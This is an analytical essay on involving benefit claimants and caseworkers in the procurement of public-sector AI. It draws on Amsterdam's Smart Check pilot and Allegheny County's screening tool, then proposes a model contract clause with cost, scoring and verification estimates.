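The evidence of bias is weaker than it appears in the table. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, only about 18 more women than men would have been wrongly flagged, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The pilot is also hard to compare with caseworkers because accounts of it conflict. According to the joint investigation, people reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced their screening.

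### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very hard to justify, and that political parties would rightly have criticised him. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives claimants more credit. In its account, the pilot produced positive results on the chosen measures, but the elected city council, which had the final decision, shared the Participation Council's concerns, and this led to the end of the project. That fits poorly with the journalists' account, in which city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start and Groot Wassink announced the decision as his own. The claimants' opposition may have made him more sensitive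 to criticism. But the city carried on for 20 months after the claimants asked it to stop, and ended the project only once it had results from real applicants.

Later official descriptions of Smart Check leave out the Participation Council's objection. The national Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use and lists three impact assessments, but still presents the model as fairer and more effective than staff. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, without mentioning that the council wanted the project to stop. A reader of either document could take Smart Check for a successful example of participation. These omissions support Pandey and Saxena's argument that official records tend to lose the strongest objections.

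### Would a binding requirement have changed the outcome?

Requiring a participation record would probably have changed very little, because Amsterdam could have produced one. Claimants and their representatives had attended several meetings before the pilot and put their views in writing, and the city could point to variables it had removed. The record would have been weakest on timing, since the city had already spent two years on the idea.

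A requirement that applied only to purchases might not have covered Smart Check. City staff built it in-house at an estimated cost of €500,000, and the only outside contract in that estimate was €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city could have completed the model and run the pilot without buying the software.

If the Participation Council had had a veto, the project would have ended in March 2022. That would have saved some of the money and spared some applicants a needless investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have backed Smart Check. If he was right, a veto would have blocked the project even if the model had been good.

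Stopping the project also left the caseworkers' bias in place. The city discovered that bias only because it compared the model with its existing procedure, and a veto might have prevented the comparison. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process also meant choosing to accept its flaws. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said claimants had always told the city so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

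A rule that elected councillors receive the claimants' letter and the executive's written answer might have made more difference. Councillors could then have had a year to debate the project before the pilot. Instead, Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Councillors might still have approved the pilot, since the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all supported the project.

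The Participation Council did not last much longer than Smart Check. The executive proposed abolishing it in December 2023, and the city council agreed in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the abolition to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not show that the city was punishing its critics. The city planned to spend about a year consulting claimants' organisations without a standing council.

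National law still required the city to let claimants advise early on policy, so Amsterdam created a replacement council in early 2025. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council has six to 12 members, and the executive must again weigh its advice but need not follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. The rule also prevents those who argued over Smart Check from bringing that experience to the next proposal as members.

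### Six meetings in Allegheny County

Claimants in Amsterdam at least had a formal chance to object, but the families whom an algorithm would score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have had hardly any. The county issued a tender for "decision support tools" in 2014 and began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk, and staff decide whether to refer the report for investigation.

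Three of the six meetings the county counts as community engagement took place early in the project. The county's process evaluation, which Pandey and Saxena examined, lists outside stakeholders including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, along with the county's own caseworkers, supervisors and managers. None of the documents the researchers examined lists families scored by the tool as participants. Some parents may have attended through an advocacy group, but if so, the county did not record what they said as parents.

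Participants discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. That may have reassured people worried about privacy, but it didn't address the more basic objection that such a tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Brown and colleagues recorded this objection in 2019, in separate research with affected families. Families who depend on public services may also have more of their lives recorded in the county's data. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered the objection about poverty as a design question, even to reject it.

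In an ethics review that the county published in 2017, the reviewers disagreed, arguing that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise serious ethical issues. Their argument is strong if hotline staff would otherwise miss children in danger. But a family could accept that the tool was accurate and still object to the county using signs of poverty to decide whom to investigate. Neither greater accuracy nor involving only caseworkers would answer that objection.

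The county was still evaluating the tool in 2024. It measured how accurate the scores were and the racial disparities in the reports that staff screened in. Neither measure could show whether families thought the county should be scoring them.

### When operators correct the score

Caseworkers appear to have reduced one of the tool's harms, racial disparity, after it went into use. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, as summarised by Pandey and Saxena, found that the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% when workers made the decisions. The workers looked at each family's circumstances as a whole and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

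The first figure is an estimate of what would have happened if the county had followed the scores automatically, because staff made the actual decisions. A smaller gap also does not prove that staff made the right decision in each case. They could narrow it by overlooking children who needed help as well as by sparing families who did not need investigating.

Still, the finding is good evidence for letting operators overrule a score. It does little to show whether involving them in design improves a system, because a caseworker who had never attended a design meeting could have made the same corrections. It also doesn't support substituting caseworkers for families, who might have wanted no score at all.

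An agency also cannot assume that human judgement will reduce bias. Allegheny's workers narrowed a gap that the algorithm would have produced, while Amsterdam's caseworkers were already biased before the city introduced an algorithm. An agency therefore needs to measure the errors its staff and its model make separately, and then the errors they make together.

### Projects where users changed more, or nothing

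Residents' opposition helped add data-sharing limits to Oakland's plate-reader contract, but similar opposition did not stop Detroit's councillors from renewing police face recognition in 2020.

Two other Amsterdam projects involved residents for longer than Smart Check did. For a prototype route planner, the city worked with people with mobility impairments and an organisation that represents them, from design to evaluation. These participants stood to benefit from the product, which makes agreement easier than between claimants and fraud investigators. For software that recognises objects in public spaces, the city surveyed residents in August 2023 about images from camera cars. In 2024 it set up a citizen panel to work alongside experts and officials throughout research and development.

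According to openresearch.amsterdam, the survey guided the camera team's work and the panel gained a detailed understanding of the technology. The platform's guidelines do not list any feature that either group of residents asked for, or any that the city changed or refused to change as a result. The two projects may well have given residents more influence than Smart Check gave claimants, but a buyer could not confirm this from the city's account.

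## How could a participation requirement be written, checked and paid for?

A participation requirement could have made Amsterdam record what residents asked for in its two citizen projects and what the city changed as a result. Several organisations have published advice or model contract terms since 2025. Most explain how to involve people but don't specify what happens to a purchase if an agency fails to do so.

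### What the current proposals leave open

Connected by Data and ParticipationAI, a group based in Spain that works on public involvement in AI, launched their principles on 6 October 2025. *Open Government, AI Procurement & Public Participation (OGP Summit Fringe Event)* (Davies, 2025) lists procurement officials and campaigners among the intended audience. In *Washington Workshop*, Davies (2025) says the principles should offer a vision of how participation shapes public AI, practical steps for authorities, and supporting guidance. The two groups tested the draft with governments and discussed it with officials from more than ten countries. But they have no power over those governments, so a council could endorse the principles and ignore them at its next purchase, unless it had also written them into its own rules.

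Two American guides have the same weakness. Taraaz's *Key Considerations for Responsible AI Procurement in the Public Sector* (2025) introduces a report for local governments, written with the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience and based on interviews with public employees and procurement experts. It covers engagement with the public, city workers and unions, as well as pilots and AI features that vendors add to existing contracts. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025), written for city agencies, is more specific about purchases. It suggests that residents comment on the tender, the criteria for choosing a vendor and the contract terms. It also recognises that AI can displace city employees or affect them in other ways. However, an agency may decide that engagement is not "necessary or feasible", and the guidance does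 not require it to publish its reasons.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* recommends that contracts for systems with substantial risk require the vendor to attend community meetings and specify how it must address people's concerns. These duties would apply only after the agency has chosen the vendor. The guide also recommends a right to end the contract over performance failures or "rights concerns", but it doesn't connect that right to a missed meeting or an unanswered complaint.

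A contract term about the product is easier to enforce than one about participation. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes how a buyer can turn an ethical principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause. In its example, staff must be able to override every AI recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. An inspector can test this in a few minutes, but can't test "involve the community" until the buyer defines who must be involved, when, and what record must be kept.

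*The urban right to AI*, Rashid Mushkani's doctoral thesis, goes furthest towards defining them. It proposes making recruitment, facilitation and pay contract deliverables, and setting checkpoints from the first definition of the problem to the system's retirement. A standing panel of 12 to 18 residents would meet every quarter, with pay, childcare and translation. The panel could block a project at the first checkpoint if, for example, the city had not ruled out certain uses. Later, it could mostly only recommend a pause, and a council committee would authorise high-impact systems. Mushkani acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework through a full municipal purchase, and that a city could complete every workshop and form without changing the system.

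In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would record how the agency recruited people, what role each played, what they consented to, what they were paid and how others may reuse their contributions. It would also link each contribution to a specific change in the system. A template clause treats a vendor's failure to deliver as a "material non-conformance", which would give the buyer a contractual remedy. So far Mushkani has checked that the data format works and compared it with documents from four urban projects, but these checks do not show that a busy council would keep the ledger up to date.

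AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* argues that conditions must be legally enforceable and that failure to meet them must be grounds for rejecting or voiding a contract. Most of the others omit such a consequence. The paper covers accountability measures in general, so a buyer would still have to write the condition on participation.

### A model clause for benefits software

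A council that wanted to combine these ideas could adopt a rule like this one for AI that helps to process benefit claims:

> 1. This rule covers any AI system that affects who gets a benefit, how much they get, how soon they get it, or what evidence claimants must supply. It applies to purchases, gifts, trials, shared contracts, systems that staff build themselves, and AI features that a vendor adds to existing software.
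> 2. Thirty claimants and ten caseworkers take part. An independent claimants' organisation recruits half of the claimants and draws the other half at random from those who answer a letter sent to all claimants. Caseworkers choose their own representatives.
> 3. Participants meet before the council approves a specification or, if the system doesn't need one, before the council accepts the system. They first discuss whether to use AI at all, and consider at least two alternatives. They meet again before launch, before renewal, and before any significant change in how the system treats claims.
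> 4. The council publishes who recruited the participants, which groups they came from, when they met and what information they received. It lists each proposal with the change it led to or the reason the council refused it. It also publishes how many participants opposed the system, and attaches a statement that the participants wrote themselves.
> 5. A reviewer from outside the council checks this record within 15 working days and contacts ten participants at random. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the council may proceed.
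> 6. The council may not approve the specification, sign a contract, launch the system or renew it until the reviewer accepts the record for that stage. Councillors may overrule the reviewer by a public vote, with written reasons.
> 7. The vendor attends sessions held after the contract is awarded, answers questions and tests agreed changes. If it doesn't, the council withholds the payment due at that stage, and may end the contract after repeated failures.
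> 8. In an emergency, the council may use a system for up to 60 days without these steps. It may not extend that period.

The first paragraph covers more systems than New York's test for deciding which AI deserves public engagement. That test includes systems that determine a person's eligibility for benefits or the amount, or that change the risk of harm. A council could argue that a risk score determines neither eligibility nor amount, so the clause explicitly mentions evidence and delay. It also covers new features because the Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* advises English councils to reconsider equality and data protection risks when AI arrives through an upgrade or a contract change.

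The clause places most duties on the council because procurement law restricts what a buyer can demand of vendors before the award. The council also has to start earlier than its procurement staff usually do. *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies* (Richardson, 2021) notes that procurement staff are not always included when a department decides it needs a technology. It recommends writing down the problem, the policy the technology would serve and any overlap with existing tools before choosing how to seek bids. Claimants and caseworkers could work from that document if the department gave it to them while it was still a draft.

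For caseworkers, Connected by Data's *Worker voice in public sector procurement of digital and AI systems* offers a more developed model. It is a toolkit for Welsh public bodies and trade unions, linked to a 2023 Welsh law on social partnership and procurement. A union can choose representatives, brief them and support them if they criticise management. Claimants seldom have anything similar, so they need the independent organisation described in paragraph 2.

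The parts of the clause differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Part of the clause | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covering gifts, free tools and updates | Evidence | Employees of seven US cities described AI arriving by these routes |
| Claimants themselves, and not only people who know them | Some evidence | In surveys, non-claimants overestimated how favourably claimants viewed AI |
| Independent recruitment | Judgement | Project leads usually choose participants, but independent recruiters might not choose better |
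| Meeting before the specification | Some evidence | Amsterdam's claimants came in after two years of design and could change only details |
| Discussing alternatives | Some evidence | In Haringey, about 20 of 1,287 responses raised options the council had left out |
| Forty people and four sessions | Judgement | A balance between variety and cost |
| A reviewer who can refuse | Some evidence | FDA specialists and British panels can demand better work; health-record certifiers missed obvious omissions |
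| Calls to ten participants | Arithmetic | Depends on random selection and on people answering |
| Override by councillors | Judgement | Elected people keep the final decision |
| Withholding payment | Judgement | Gives the vendor a reason to attend without stopping the service |
| One 60-day emergency period | Judgement | Detroit allows any number of extensions |

The consequences in paragraphs 6 and 7 mostly fall on the council and the vendor. If the reviewer finds a serious fault after launch, the council should return to its previous procedure in an orderly way, because switching the software off overnight could delay payments to the people the rule is meant to protect.

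### Scoring what vendors offer

Once the council seeks bids, it can also compare how well vendors plan to work with users after the award. Suppose participation carries 10 of the 100 points. Bidder A is strong on everything else but offers no participation, while bidder B has a weaker product and an excellent plan:

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else (90 points) | 90%, or 81 points | 75%, or 67.5 points |
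| Participation (10 points) | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 81 | 77.5 |

Bidder A wins without promising to meet any claimants. Participation would need to be worth slightly more than 13 points for B to win. But a higher weight would also let a persuasive plan make up for inaccurate or insecure software, and large companies employ specialists to write such plans.

A pass-or-fail minimum would exclude A, but it should be one that any competent vendor can meet, such as attending the sessions, providing a test version and explaining how the score works. Otherwise the council might exclude the best software because its vendor didn't make a commitment that added little. The council could still award points for plans that go beyond the minimum.

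Price competition can undermine even a good minimum requirement. If each vendor has to include the cost of the sessions in its bid, the vendor that plans the fewest can charge the least. The council can avoid this by running the sessions itself or by setting a fixed sum in the tender that every bidder must include for them. Vendors then compete on the product and on how they would respond to users.

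### Checking whether the record is true

Under paragraph 5 of the clause, the reviewer contacts ten participants. If a fifth of the names on a long list are not genuine, the chance that ten names picked at random are all genuine is about 11% (0.8^10), so the reviewer has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. With a list of only 40 names, that chance rises to about 92%, because each genuine name checked leaves a larger share of false ones among the rest.

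Ten calls are much less likely to expose a small deception. If only 5% of the names are false, the reviewer has a 40% chance of finding one. Missed calls also weaken the check. If six of the ten people answer, the chance of catching a list that is one-fifth false falls to 74%, and it may be lower still because the unanswered calls are more likely to be the ones to invented participants. The reviewer should therefore ask for other proof of attendance, such as a payment record, for anyone who cannot be reached.

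These calculations concern whether people took part, but real people can take part in a sham process. The calls are more useful if the reviewer also asks what each person proposed, whether the council's summary is accurate, and whether anyone discussed the option of not buying. One person's faulty memory should not block a purchase, but if several people say the vendor had already been chosen, the reviewer should check the dates on the contract documents.

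Claimants have to agree to these calls in advance, and some will not want the council to know what they say. The claimants' organisation could pass their contact details directly to the reviewer, who would report the findings without names.

A later update can also undo a change after the reviewer has approved the record. Mushkani's ledger turns people's concerns into tests that the buyer repeats after each update. Suppose claimants complain that the software gives higher risk scores to people whose wages vary from week to week, and the vendor corrects it. The council could keep 20 pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the pattern of wages. If an update again gives the paired claims different scores, the council has grounds to refuse it. This works for faults that software can reproduce, but it would not work for a claimant's objection to being scored at all.

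### What it would cost

Paying 40 people $40 an hour for four two-hour sessions costs $12,800. That is only part of the bill. With plausible but invented prices for everything else, the budget might be:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time in sessions | 40 people, 8 hours each at $40 | $12,800 |
| Reading beforehand | 40 people, 2 hours each at $40 | $3,200 |
| Facilitation | 8 days at $1,000 | $8,000 |
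| Travel, childcare and interpreting | $40 per person per session | $6,400 |
| Recruitment | Fee to the claimants' organisation | $5,000 |
| Reviewer | 3 days at $800 | $2,400 |
| Rooms and food | $500 per session | $2,000 |
| Total | | $39,800 |

How much $39,800 adds in relative terms depends on the price of the system. A predictive policing tool from PredPol cost $50,000, according to a presentation of the American city study by Johnson and colleagues, so participation on this scale would have added 80% to the cost. It would have added less than 2% to Oakland's $2.25 million contract for license plate readers. Repeating the exercise for all 445 high-impact uses in the US government's 2025 inventory would cost about $18 million. That is 0.3% of the $5.6 billion that federal agencies have committed to AI projects, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy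 AI?* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of projects.

Larger exercises cost far more per person. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British Parliament commissioned in 2019, had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members who met over six weekends. That is about £4,800 per member, compared with roughly $1,000 in the table. Members had to learn about a whole field of policy, whereas claimants would already have direct experience of the benefits system.

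In a procurement notice, the Scottish Government (2025) said high-quality participation could be "too resource intensive for governments to use more widely" under financial pressure, and asked whether technology could help. Online tools can save money on rooms and travel. But if a council replaced discussion with an online form, participants could not question the vendor or hear how the system affects others, which is much of the reason for paying them to take part.

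It would be absurd to spend $39,800 on user participation for a $20-a-month subscription, even if caseworkers used it to summarise every claimant's file. The council could instead hold one set of sessions on all tools that summarise files, agree conditions for them, and approve later products that meet those conditions. For a small change to an existing system, payments to eight people for two sessions would total $1,280.

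Participation also needs funding before the purchase has a budget. New York's pilot Community Compensation Fund gives city employees gift cards to pay residents who help with design research. A central fund like this would let a department involve claimants before it had decided to buy anything, and the department would be less able to save money by leaving them out. Before paying claimants, the council should check how the payments would affect their benefits. A claimant who earned $320 on a panel and lost $300 in benefits as a result would gain only $20.

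### Delay and added procedure

The delay caused by sessions may matter more than the money spent on them. Amsterdam hoped that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year. If the model had worked as planned, every three months of delay would have cost the city €600,000 in lost savings, many times the budget in the table. Delay can also hurt claimants if the new system would have paid them faster.

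In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that American lawyers rely too heavily on procedure to make government legitimate and accountable. He says each new procedure takes staff time and gives well-funded opponents another way to block a decision, and that an agency that cannot act also loses the public's confidence. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that officials are safer following a bad process than achieving a good result, so requirements pile up until they overwhelm the people building a service. OMB's M-25-21 similarly tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but also to keep risk management proportionate to the risk.

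Their argument applies to the model clause, which adds a review, a public record and at least one more ground for a lawsuit. Detroit's dispute over a report posted too late was still in court three years after the vote. The clause could limit this risk by stating that a missed step must still be carried out but does not automatically void the contract. That would weaken the deterrent AI Now wants, since a council might risk buying the software first and holding the meetings later.

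The clause provides some protection against delay, because the first sessions can take place while the department studies the market, which it should be doing anyway, and the reviewer has a deadline. But a council that wanted to avoid scrutiny could underfund the reviewer and let the deadline pass. An annual count of records that passed without review would at least expose this.

Pahlka's criticism also suggests how to write the requirement. She strongly advocates testing services with the people who use them, and objects to rules that displace that work. A team that regularly meets claimants already has dated notes, drafts and lists of decisions, so the reviewer should accept those as they are and ask for a special form only when something is missing. The council could also let the whole rule expire after five years unless it votes to keep it, so that the rule would not continue by default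 if it had achieved nothing.

### Permission to ask questions

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency generally needs OMB's approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more members of the public within a year, even if answering is voluntary. The full process includes two periods of public notice and often takes more than six months. An agency required to consult claimants under a federal version of the clause could therefore have to wait for OMB's approval first.

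The law is less restrictive than this suggests. It does not cover questions to federal employees about their work, so agencies can survey their own caseworkers. It also exempts opinions gathered at public meetings, and open conversation is generally less likely to be covered than a questionnaire. However, the model clause requires every participant to answer whether the system should be used at all. In a closed panel of 30 claimants, that could count as asking ten or more people an identical question. Even the reviewer's ten calls could reach the threshold. Making nine calls would avoid it for a single purchase, and would lower the chance of catching a list that is one-fifth false only from 89% to 87%. But an agency that makes several purchases a year would soon reach the threshold anyway.

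The practical solution is for the agency to get one general approval for a standard set of questions and use it for every AI purchase. OMB already offers faster approval for some voluntary feedback on services. Congress could also exempt participation in AI purchases from approval when it passes the requirement. The Act binds federal agencies, so councils and states mostly don't need this approval.

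### Large vendors and small ones

Fixed costs are easier for large companies to bear. If a vendor had to organise $39,800 worth of sessions for every bid, a firm hoping to win a $50,000 contract would not bid. Contracts might then go to companies that had public engagement departments but no better products. This is a strong argument against making vendors prove past participation, and it is why the clause has the council pay for the sessions and hold most of them itself. A small firm only has to send someone who understands the product. It may even have an advantage, since that person is more likely to be able to change the product.

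Large vendors, by contrast, can refuse the terms. Councils could gain bargaining power by adopting the same clause and buying together, although each would still need to discuss local use with its own claimants.

A shared clause would fit how governments already write contracts. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate and only 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. Adding a participation requirement to the boilerplate would extend it to small agencies that have nobody to negotiate special terms. Staff might also copy the clause into every contract and never read it again, so it ties participation to payments and approvals that somebody has to authorise.

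### Who turns up, and for whom they speak

Thirty claimants cannot represent everyone who receives a benefit. Even if the council chose them at random and everyone agreed to come, a vote of 15 to 15 would be compatible with anything from about 32% to 68% support among all claimants. In practice, people with poor health, irregular shifts or little English will be harder to recruit. The published tally should therefore be used to show that objections exist and to make the council answer them, never as an opinion poll.

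New York's guidance on choosing methods is sensible. It says that requests for written comments tend to attract experts and advocates, public meetings are better for giving information than for getting it, surveys can reach many people, and workshops and panels suit small groups. A council could use the panel to find out what claimants worry about, then survey more of them to learn how common each worry is. The panel should come first, because officials who write the survey without it may leave out the most important question.

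Participants can also get tired. A council that bought ten systems a year and asked the same 40 people to attend every session would take up 80 hours of each person's time, or two working weeks. Grouping similar tools would reduce the burden, as would a standing panel with limited terms. Experienced members are harder to mislead, but they may come to share the officials' point of view. Replacing a third of the members each year would keep some of that experience without letting anyone stay indefinitely.

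Organised groups may try to control the process. A claimants' association might recruit only people who share its opposition to automation, a union might defend jobs the software would make unnecessary, and a vendor might give money to a friendly charity. Such groups often know more than anyone else about what goes wrong, so excluding them would be a mistake. The clause gives the association only half of the claimants' places and fills the rest by lot. The council should also publish any funding or other ties between a participant and a vendor, and hire a facilitator who works for neither.

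A group that captured the reviewer would gain limited power, because the reviewer judges only the evidence of participation and councillors can overrule that judgment. Someone who believes claimants have a right to refuse automated scoring would still have to persuade the councillors.
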